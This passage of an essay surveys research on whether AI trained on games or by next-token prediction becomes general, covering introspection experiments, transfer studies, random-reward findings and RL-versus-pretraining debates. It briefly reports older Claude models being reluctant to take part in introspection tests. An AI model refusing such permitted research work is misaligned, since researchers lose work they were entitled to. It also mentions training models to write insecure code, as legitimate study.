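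The discovered rule did better than existing rules on the standard set of Atari games, and it beat several leading methods on tasks that weren't used to discover it. An outside process that optimised only for reward had therefore improved how agents learn, and the agents didn't need to know the rule that was changing them. This is evidence that some improvements in learning don't require the agent to have a self-model. It isn't evidence that a self-model arose unplanned, because the agents gained no control over their learning.

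Liu and van der Schaar's worry then applies to the process that searched for the rule, because people still designed that process, chose the environments and decided when to stop. Adding another automatic process above it would shift the worry to the new process. Evolution has no model of itself, yet it produced animals that learn and people who can plan their own learning. This suggests that the outermost process doesn't need a self-model, even if the most flexible learners it produces do have one.

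An agent that meets something entirely new and can't wait for an outside process to retrain it has to notice that its old methods are failing and try others. That takes some form of self-assessment and some control over its own learning, so the case for a self-model is strongest here. The case for explicit reflection like the athlete's is weaker, since an agent might adjust without being able to describe what it was doing.

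### Can language models predict and describe themselves?

Researchers can test language models for self-knowledge by asking them questions, but the answers alone are poor evidence. A model may correctly call itself a language model only because it learned to say so in training. Human writing is also full of people describing their thoughts, so a model can produce convincing descriptions of its inner life without examining itself.

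Felix Binder and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models on the same facts about that behaviour. The first models' predictions were more accurate, which suggests that they had information that wasn't in the training examples. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel add that a model might make such predictions by running through the hypothetical situation and seeing what it would say, without representing anything about its own states.

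In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a particular behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles or writing insecure code, with no text that described the behaviour. When asked about themselves, the models often described what they had learned, though they had not been trained to do so. A model trained on risky choices would call itself bold, and one trained on insecure code would say that its code was insecure.

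The descriptions look like learning awareness, since they concern a change that training had made. But some of them may have a simpler explanation, which is that training on gambles makes all of a model's answers bolder, including its answers about itself. In an experiment that Singh and colleagues summarise, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making decisions, and the models could then report those weights accurately. This result is harder to explain in the same way, because random weights have no tone that could carry over into other answers. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been reporting stored facts about themselves rather than observing their decisions as they made them.

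### Injecting a thought

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models can report what is happening inside them at the time. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found patterns of activations that represented particular concepts. For text in capital letters, he recorded a model's activations as it read such text and subtracted its activations from a comparison prompt. In an unrelated conversation, he then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. In one case the model reported a thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

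Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the most suitable layer and strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that their false-alarm rate was around zero, so a habit of always answering yes doesn't explain their successes.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's description of its state must be accurate. The description must also depend on the state, so that a different state would produce a different description. The state must affect the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state.

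The last condition rules out answers that only look like introspection. If researchers stimulate the activations for "love" and ask a model what it is thinking about, it may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" just because the stimulation makes that word more likely. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. A pattern for shouting, for example, has no obvious connection with the answer "yes", so the model seems to need an extra step to reach that answer. He acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and that he didn't find the representation itself.

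In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model described the word as an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activations from before the reply, it described the word as intentional. The model apparently uses its earlier activations to determine whether it intended a word, although here the manipulation led it to the wrong answer.

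These abilities were unplanned in the sense that Lindsey tested production models, which had not been trained to detect injections. Other training still affected the results. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better.

### What the replications found

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inject patterns into Claude, so they have repeated the experiment on models whose parameters are public. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models with 821 concepts. Both models often detected an injection, and neither reported one in the control trials. There were only 30 controls for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. The models frequently detected an injection but named the wrong concept, with apples an unusually common guess, so detecting an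 injection and identifying it seem to be separate abilities.

Results also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 75.2% to 37.9% when the prompt included a document about introspection, though such a document had improved the results of a smaller Qwen model. If a model could reliably detect its own states, its accuracy presumably wouldn't vary so much with the contents of the prompt.

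Singh and colleagues go further and ask what the models detect. In Lindsey's design, a model's state is unusual in exactly the trials where someone has altered its activations, so a model that detects only that something is odd would do just as well as one that detects the alteration. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they altered only the text, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

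Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when their only choices were injection or no injection. But they also frequently reported an injection when the researchers had changed only the text. When the researchers offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Google's Gemma-3-27B did well with two answers but also failed with three.

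Singh and colleagues found a more basic problem with another kind of test, in which a model has to predict labels that researchers computed from its activations. One such test concerned conflicts between a model's stored belief, such as that the capital of France is Paris, and a false claim in its prompt, such as that the capital is Rome. The labels sorted the strength of each belief into three groups. Llama 3-70B predicted the label for its stored belief correctly 46% of the time. A simple probe given only the representations of "France" and "Rome" from before the model processed them was right 50% of the time. The model therefore didn't need to examine its own states to score 46%.

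These criticisms don't show that language models can't introspect. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude, and they think training could probably teach a model to distinguish an injection from a manipulated prompt. Their definition is also demanding, since it requires evidence that a model represents its own states as such. They point out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a measurement passed a threshold.

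Such an alarm might still be useful for generality. KataGo would benefit from any reliable signal that its judgement had stopped working, even if the mechanism was simple and didn't require it to examine its own activations. The language models' sensitivity to odd states might be the beginning of such a signal. But so far researchers have mostly produced those states artificially, and Lindsey is unsure how his results carry over to ordinary use.

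## Whether training on games transfers to other tasks

In 2020, Ngo distinguished two ways a machine could become general. People could train it on each task separately, or train it on some tasks so that its abilities carry over to others. AlphaZero's developers took the first approach, training a new network for each game. But nobody can train a machine separately for a task nobody has thought of, so general intelligence, as defined here, needs some *transfer*, which means improvement on untrained tasks caused by training on others.

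### Chess lessons and school mathematics

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players score half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, which puts the average player above about 69% of non-players. Chess may have improved their cognitive ability, or clever people may be more likely to take up the game and stay with it. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by giving chess lessons to some children and not to others.

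Sala and Gobet pooled experiments of this kind in 2016. Children who had chess lessons finished 0.34 standard deviations ahead of the comparison group, so the average chess pupil did better than about 63% of that group. The advantage was 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in reading, and it grew with the length of the course. *Your move*, a study of chess and mathematics scores, took this as a sign that chess skills carry over to school subjects. It also cites the plausible explanation that chess involves coordinates, rows, diagonals and constant calculation.

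Sala and Gobet themselves were doubtful because of how the experiments chose their comparison groups. Most compared chess pupils with children who did nothing new. Any new activity can raise scores temporarily, because it is exciting and because teachers and pupils expect it to help. An *active control group* does a different new activity, so it gets the same boost. Only one of the chess studies in their 2017 review had such a group, and in that study the chess pupils' advantage was 0.10.

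*Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) reports the effects below on abilities only loosely related to the training, using only comparisons with active control groups and correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Effects are in standard deviations, with the number of samples in brackets.

| Training | All control groups, uncorrected | Active control groups only, corrected |
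|---|---|---|
| Chess, children | 0.13 (9) | 0.01 (3) |
| Music, children | 0.19 (36) | −0.02 (17) |
| Working memory, children | 0.13 (25) | 0.01 (15) |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 (32) | −0.01 (34) |
| All kinds of training pooled | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Three samples alone would prove very little about chess. The result is convincing because every other kind of training shows the same pattern, and chance explains all the remaining differences between them.

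Training does transfer to closely related tasks. Sala and Gobet found that children who trained their working memory improved on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations, even when compared with active control groups. This fits an old theory that transfer depends on how much two tasks have in common. Expert chess players rely largely on tens of thousands of familiar arrangements of pieces, which don't help with algebra.

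The result applies only partly to machines. A child who starts chess lessons can already see, talk, remember and plan, so the lessons may add little. A network with random parameters starts with none of these abilities and may train on millions of games. The experiments also tested one activity at a time. They are evidence against the idea that mastering one difficult game improves general reasoning, but they don't show what would happen to a learner that practised thousands of different games.

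### A world with thousands of games

DeepMind tried this in a simulated world called XLand. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues varied the landscape, the goals and the other players (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to stay out of an opponent's sight. The agent saw the world from its own position and received a description of its goal and a reward for every moment the goal was satisfied. The controls, the physics and the set of objects (cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours) stayed the same.

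The researchers trained five generations of agents. Agents in each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The final agent had trained on 700,000 games. The researchers tested it on 11,746 tasks it had never seen and on 42 more that they designed by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. Because some tasks offer far more reward than others, they divided the agent's reward on each task by the reward that the best mixture of their existing agents could get.

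| Result on held-out tasks | After the second generation | After the fifth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the agent earned any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

The tasks on which the final agent earned nothing were impossible even for a person. A median of 112% means that it beat the reference agents, not that it played perfectly. Part of the rise in scores came from switching to the ordinary reward in the third generation. The researchers had rewarded the first two generations for repeatedly achieving a goal and then undoing it, because agents that did this explored more.

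On unfamiliar tasks, the agent often experimented until it recognised that it had reached its goal. After about 30 minutes of further training on a new task, it often improved dramatically, while agents trained on it from scratch often learned nothing.

### Learning within a few tries

Two years later, DeepMind made XLand harder by adding rules that the agent might not know. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes an agent called AdA that has to discover such rules by experiment. It gets several tries at each task and keeps its memory when the world resets between them.

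AdA trained on tasks with one to six tries. The researchers then fixed its parameters and gave it 1,000 new tasks, with up to 13 tries at each. It did better with more tries on over 80% of them. In one task, it spent its first tries combining different pairs of objects, sometimes reaching a dead end. Once it had found the right pair, it repeated the solution more and more efficiently. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

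A trained AlphaZero can't do this, since it learns nothing from its match games. AdA's network didn't change during the test either, but training had shaped how the network used its memory, so the agent could learn from what it had just seen and the reward it had just received. This weakens the sceptics' argument from AlphaZero, because it shows that an outside process that only increases reward can produce a player that learns for itself.

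XLand's contents still limit what AdA can learn. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA's training had hardly ever required this skill.

All the held-out tasks in both projects also took place in XLand, with the same kinds of object and the same controls. Finding a way through an unfamiliar landscape to an unfamiliar goal is far beyond a chess network, but the agents were still adapting within one family of worlds. Their training helped with similar tasks, as memory training helped children with other memory tasks. The results don't show whether the agents would be any better at a task that had nothing to do with coloured blocks.

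### SIMA 2 and what Gemini brings to it

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a DeepMind agent that follows instructions in ordinary language across different games. It works from the screen image and uses a keyboard and mouse. DeepMind built it from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model already trained on large amounts of text and images. The developers first trained this model to imitate recorded human play, while also training it on some of Gemini's original data. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check. The training covered three research simulations and seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*.

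The developers kept other games out of the training. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 out of 50 kinds, compared with two for its predecessor, SIMA 1. SIMA 2 also played through the first 15 to 20 minutes of *The Gunk*, a story game with a suction tool unlike anything in its training, although a person was giving it instructions. It could also walk to named places in photorealistic scenes that another DeepMind model had generated.

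People find these tests hard too. Players who knew other video games but were new to these succeeded on about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA, a Viking survival game that DeepMind had also held out from training. The developers advise against comparing these figures directly with the agent's, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore badly. People also learned so fast that after two or three tasks they no longer counted as beginners.

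Much of SIMA 2's breadth comes from Gemini. Its game training used only English, but it can follow instructions in French, German or Mandarin, and it understands a picture of an axe followed by a picture of a tree as an instruction. When told to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, it works out that this means the red house. Minecraft was new to its game training but not to Gemini, which had learned from online text and pictures about the game. ASKA is a better test in this respect because it only came out in 2024.

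Gemini needed the game training to do this. Without it, Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the ten training worlds, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even after considerable effort to find prompts that would help them. The language model seems to have supplied knowledge of what things are and what instructions mean, and the game training taught it to act on that knowledge. The comparison with SIMA 1 can't show exactly how much each contributed, because the two agents differ in more than their starting model.

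*SIMA 2* also reports how the game training affected Gemini's other abilities. The table gives the change in score relative to the original model.

| Test | After imitating human play | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science questions | −16.3% | −19.5% |

Learning to play ten games helped the model with other games but made it somewhat worse at everything else on the list. The developers call these losses minor, though a 15% loss in mathematics is hard to describe that way. The losses are small compared with those of some other models, which lost the ability to hold a conversation after training only on actions.

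SIMA 2 can keep learning in a new game without human examples. In the game ASKA, one Gemini model can propose tasks and another can score the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent then trains on the results. When the developers fixed the list of tasks, the agent's scores rose steadily until they passed 50, the threshold for success, across the whole set. This is a practical way to handle unfamiliar games, but it isn't transfer, because the agent still trains on each task separately and a model now supplies the reward that people used to supply.

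### Language models that practise on games

The losses in SIMA 2 might be due to what it practised, since pressing keys has little in common with algebra. Other researchers have trained language models on games to try to improve their reasoning. *Play to Generalize* (2025) used reinforcement learning on visual games to train models that accept images and text, and reports that they became better at mathematics and at questions from a range of academic subjects. *SPIRAL* (2025) is closer to AlphaZero because it trains language models by self-play on zero-sum games. Its central claim is that this encourages reasoning.

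If these results hold up, they are the kind of far transfer that Gobet and Sala could not find in people. But they don't show that a game can teach reasoning from scratch, because the models had already learned from text before they played. *Play to Generalize* describes reinforcement learning as a way to "unlock" reasoning in an existing model. Similarly, someone who has read many mathematical proofs might get better at writing them after practising a game that rewards careful step-by-step thinking. A chess network has not been trained on text, so it has no such earlier learning for the game to unlock.

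*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) trained an agent built on a language model to play Minesweeper, then tested it on FrozenLake, where the player must cross a grid without falling into a hole. It also trained a second agent on FrozenLake and tested it on Minesweeper. Both agents improved as they played the new game, although their parameters were now fixed, and the paper concludes that they had learned how to reason and plan in general. The improvement alone doesn't establish this, because a language model that had never practised any game might also work out the rules of FrozenLake after a few attempts.

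Researchers train models on mathematics more often than on games, because a program can check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 openly available models that did very well on recent mathematics tests. It compared their results on other reasoning tasks, such as science questions, coding and planning, and on tasks that need less reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. Only some of the models had carried their gains over to other areas. A high score on the practised task therefore doesn't reliably show that a model has improved at anything else.

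### When random rewards work too

A finding from 2025 makes all such gains harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math, a language model specialised in mathematics, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its accuracy still rose substantially, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts.

In ordinary training of this kind, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three ways to spoil the reward:

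- A *random* reward is 1 or 0 on the toss of a coin.
- An *inverted* reward gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones.
- A *majority-incorrect* reward gives 1 to answers that match a wrong answer on which most of the model's attempts agreed.

When a coin toss decides the reward, right and wrong answers are equally likely to score above the average, so the rewards carry no information about mathematics. The model's improvement must come from something else.

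One explanation, proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, is contamination, meaning that the text the model originally learned from already contained test material. On this view, further training of almost any kind can prompt the model to recall answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* identifies layers inside the network that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what needs explaining.

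*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on leaked questions. Training limits how far a single update can change the model, and under this limit random rewards mainly affect how widely the model spreads its choices. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. If training exaggerates the model's existing preferences, for example by squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1, the right answer rises to 57%, and the model becomes more accurate without learning anything. The same change would make it less accurate on a question where it prefers a wrong answer, and the paper warns that a model can settle confidently on poor solutions this way. The researchers believe their training questions were new to the model, although they base this on the published list of Qwen2.5-Math's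 training data.

Spurious feedback can help even without training. *TR-ICRL* (2026) gave a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, feedback on whether its answers were right and let it try again. Rewards based on the majority of the model's own answers worked best, but spurious rewards still gave better results than no feedback. On a hard question that the model always gets wrong, spurious feedback will often correctly label the answer wrong by chance, which leads the model to reconsider. On an easy question, the model tends to reach the same answer whatever the feedback.

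Training with random rewards can serve as a control in these experiments, as active control groups did in the chess studies. If a model gets better at mathematics after playing games, the cause may be what the game taught it or further training alone. Training a second model on the same game with random rewards would help to separate the two. *Play to Generalize* found that the design of the reward had a critical effect on learning. This is some evidence in its favour, because that effect would be surprising if any reward would do. The finding about random rewards also comes from mathematics training on particular models, so it gives reason for caution about the game results but does not refute them.

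### Variety, training method and starting model

The best evidence that variety matters comes from AdA. Its developers trained networks of two sizes on a pool of either 200 million or 25 billion tasks. The larger pool led to higher scores on new tasks, especially those where the agent was weakest, and the larger network benefited more. Because the developers changed the pool while holding the network's size constant, the result supports a causal claim more directly than any comparison between different agents, though only within XLand.

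Varied tasks weren't enough by themselves. Most randomly chosen tasks are too hard or too easy to teach an agent anything, so both XLand projects used automatic methods to pick tasks near the limit of what the agent could do. When Stooke and colleagues removed this selection in a later stage of training, the agent's score at the 10th percentile fell by about 65%. Early in training, an agent with neither this selection nor the special reward for exploring failed to learn any meaningful behaviour. AdA also needed a suitable kind of memory, since a standard recurrent network of similar size did not adapt. This matters for the hypothesis that reward is enough, because XLand's tasks required a wide range of abilities from the start, but agents acquired them only when their designers had arranged for the tasks to come in a manageable order.

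The starting model seems to matter most for transfer beyond one family of worlds. XLand's agents began with random parameters, and their developers showed them adapting only to new tasks within XLand. SIMA 2 trained in only ten worlds, far fewer than XLand's agents, yet it could make some progress in games with different rules, menus and scenery. This was largely because Gemini, the model it started from, had already learned what a campfire was and could read the words on the screen.

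## Whether language models show that one objective can produce generality

Much of what SIMA 2 gained from Gemini came from next-token prediction. Training adjusts a language model to give a higher probability to the token (a word or part of one) that actually comes next in a text. Models trained mainly in this way can translate, write programs and answer questions about law or cookery. If one objective this simple can produce such breadth, then AlphaZero can't be narrow just because it has only one objective.

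### Why guessing the next word might require knowledge

For each token, the model's loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a textbook says that a stone dropped from 45 metres lands after about 3 seconds, and the model has to predict the "3". With invented probabilities, the loss might look like this:

| What the model has learned | p for "3" | Loss |
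|---|---|---|
| A number from 1 to 100 comes next | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Falls like this take 1 to 10 seconds | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| How to work out the time | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Training lowers the loss, so it favours each step down the table without a separate objective for physics. Training on texts about medicine, chess or family quarrels favours other kinds of knowledge in the same way. Silver and colleagues made a similar argument about their squirrel, with a varied forest in place of varied text.

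The argument has the same weak point: there may be a narrow way to succeed. If every textbook used a height of 45 metres, a model could memorise the "3" and learn nothing about falling. Prediction favours a general rule only when the examples vary too much to memorise, and even then the model may find a rule other than the textbook's.

### Where the breadth comes from

Sceptics reply that the breadth came from people. AlphaZero's loss illustrates their point. One of its terms is −Σ π log p, where π is the probability that the search gave to each move and p is the network's own probability for that move. If π instead puts all its weight on the token that a person wrote, the term becomes −log p, the loss of a language model. So AlphaZero learns to predict the choices of its own search, which began with random play, whereas a language model learns to predict the choices of people who could already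 see, reason and talk.

Human writing also gives language models a way of laying out problems, which Roitblat said AlphaZero's designers had to provide. A physics textbook already divides the world into heights, times and speeds. So the success of language models gives very little support to the idea that a system starting from random behaviour, as AlphaZero did, could become general.

But the reply also weakens the complaint that AlphaZero has only one objective. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks by next-token prediction on records of the board game Othello. Each token stood for a square, so the networks can produce only Othello moves. They had the same objective as a language model, so the difference in breadth must come mostly from the data. Supporters of *Reward is enough* similarly argue that AlphaZero is narrow because a board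 game demands so little.

They could add that people originally learned from experience what they later wrote down. That is true, but it took many people a very long time, and a machine that started from nothing would have to repeat much of that work.

Several prominent researchers doubt that language models will advance much further. Silver objects to their reliance on human knowledge. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, he and Sutton predict that data from agents' own experience will eventually far exceed human data. The article also reports that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence to explore approaches beyond current language models. LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September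 2026).

Silver and Sutskever have both founded companies to pursue alternatives, so they evidently believe their own criticisms, but they also have a stake in being right. The critics' doubts are mostly about the limits of what the method can achieve. A system could be general in the sense used here without ever going beyond what people already know, since most people never do so either.

### A network that predicts orbits

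Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, and his laws also apply to problems that Kepler's can't solve. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns Newton's laws.

They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and wrote each one as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next position. It did this almost perfectly on solar systems it hadn't seen, with an r² above 0.9999.

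To find out what the network had learned, the researchers examined its *inductive bias*, the guesses a learner tends to make when the data allow several answers. Someone who knows Newton's laws and sees a few values of an unfamiliar quantity will first try to explain them by masses, distances and speeds. The researchers therefore made 100 small datasets in which some quantity was a simple function of these variables, trained a separate copy of the network on each, and looked at how the copies filled in the missing values.

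The network often gave different answers for orbits in similar physical states, and similar answers for orbits in very different states. If it had organised orbits by their physical state, it would have given similar answers for similar states.

In a second test, they trained the network on the strength of the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. After the network had predicted forces for other solar systems, a program searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The researchers repeated the search on five samples of predictions and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five left out the distance altogether.

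The test was not too hard. When the researchers gave a simple learning method the true masses, distances and speeds, the same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so a network that sees only positions can't work out that mass, even though the force depends on it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by adding two force values from each test system to the training data, so that only the distance was left to vary. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, but it did no better.

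### Kepler's method or Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the positions. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Even after training, its internal map of space was too rough to work out distances reliably.

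Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network would learn to handle its own small errors. They then probed the network for information about the force on the planet and the shape of its elliptical orbit. The results depended on how many past positions the network was given.

| Past positions visible | r² for the force | r² for the shape of the ellipse |
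|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Newton's laws can give the next position from only the last two. A network given the last 100 can instead fit a curve to them and continue it, as Kepler did. The network given more positions also predicted more accurately, because noise in a few positions has little effect on a curve fitted to many. Kepler's method therefore did better on the training objective, and training gave the network no incentive to find Newton's.

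The networks whose input was limited to two positions show that a general-purpose network can learn to represent forces. But Liu and colleagues chose that limit because they already knew Newton's laws. Their test was also easier because every sun in their data had the same mass. Finally, probes can't show whether a network uses the information they detect.

The orbit results are a reason for caution about any accurate predictor trained on narrow data. The network was trained only to predict positions, and more than one method could do that, so its near-perfect accuracy didn't show which method it used or what else it could do. MuZero's model was similarly limited because it only had to be right about what affected its reward.

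Vafa and colleagues found something comparable in Othello. Their networks almost always predicted legal moves, but when the researchers retrained one to report the whole board, it often got some pieces wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. It had apparently learned little more about the board than it needed to predict legal moves. This partial knowledge still helped with another task. After learning to predict moves, a transformer could be trained to tell which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random parameters.

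Human text is much broader, and it states Newton's law explicitly. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the other values were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and newer models have replaced these three, so it is weak evidence about language models today. But it suggests that a model can learn to state a law without learning to recognise where it applies.

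### What reinforcement learning adds

After learning to predict the next token, a stage researchers call *pretraining*, most leading language models now go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This second stage is closer to AlphaZero's training than pretraining is. If it creates new abilities, some of the models' breadth comes from maximising a reward. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, most of their breadth comes from pretraining.

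One way to tell the difference is to give a model many attempts at each problem. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose there are two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Afterwards it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. The expected pass@k is:

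| Attempts, k | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 5 | 46% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

On a single attempt, the trained model looks almost three times as good, but it can no longer solve a problem that the original sometimes solved.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

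With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set, the original model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them it had used valid reasoning at least once. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as currently practised, mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

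In *distillation*, by contrast, a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled model stayed well ahead of its original version even with many attempts. This fits the sceptics' view that breadth comes from the data.

### The ProRL reply

The main reply came from ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), its claim is that a model trained for long enough can solve some problems that the original couldn't solve even with a great many attempts. ProRL's developers used several methods to keep the model exploring, such as discouraging it from moving too far from an earlier version of itself and periodically updating that version.

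Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem and found some support for both sides. On hard puzzles about colouring the points of a network, the original model was right 12% of the time with one attempt and the ProRL model 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every puzzle. On a few other tasks, the ProRL model stayed ahead however many attempts they allowed. Across all the tests, the second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that the original model never solved, but failed on 175 that the original model solved.

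A model that fails a problem 1,000 times may still be able to solve it, because a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will usually fail all 1,000. In practice, though, raising a model's success rate from one in 10,000 to one in two is close to giving it a new ability.

Later results also point both ways. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The model could already solve all 29 before training when it had 64 attempts. But *AuXSpec* (2026) reports that a model that learned to write formal descriptions of what programs should do outperformed the model it started from at every number of attempts. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. *KARL* (2026) also found improvements at every number of attempts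 in agents that search for information.

### Why the results differ

Nobody knows exactly what a commercial language model saw in pretraining, so it is hard to tell whether an ability is new. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. The pretraining problems took 2 to 10 steps.

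On new problems of the same length, reinforcement learning improved the models' first attempts but not their pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the models could only occasionally solve, also raised pass@128, including on problems of up to 20 steps. Another experiment changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning helped in a new setting if about 1% of the pretraining data came from that setting, but not if the share was 0.1% or less.

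Zhang and colleagues therefore think the two sides tested different cases. Pretraining covers ordinary mathematics and programming so well that little is left to discover through reinforcement learning, while less familiar tasks leave more. Reinforcement learning adds most on tasks at the limit of what a model can already do.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) explains why such an edge exists. In its puzzle world, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers trained small models on millions of games in which they controlled how often the player switched tools in time.

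When the games included the switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, reinforcement learning usually taught the model to switch. When they included it in 1 of 232 or fewer, the model didn't learn to switch in any of the 90 training runs. Reinforcement learning made switching rarer, because it kept rewarding the key. But with four to eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, the model learned to switch in 15 of 20 runs.

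Because training compares a group of attempts at the same problem, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a run had an even chance of learning the switch when about 35 of its groups were expected to contain at least one attempt that used the switch and won. If a single attempt has one chance in 1,000 of doing so, a group of 16 has a chance of about 1.6%, and the run needs roughly 2,200 groups. If the chance is one in a million, it needs about 2.2 million. The figure of 35 depends on the training method and the model, but the number of groups needed rises in the same way as successful attempts become rarer.

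This also explains why AlphaZero could start from random play. When two random players finish a game of Go, one of them wins, so AlphaZero had successes to learn from in its first games. A network that writes random tokens will almost never write a correct proof. In mathematics, pretraining on human text supplies the first successes, which reinforcement learning can then build on. Any attempt to do without human data, such as Silver's at Ineffable Intelligence, needs another source of early successes.

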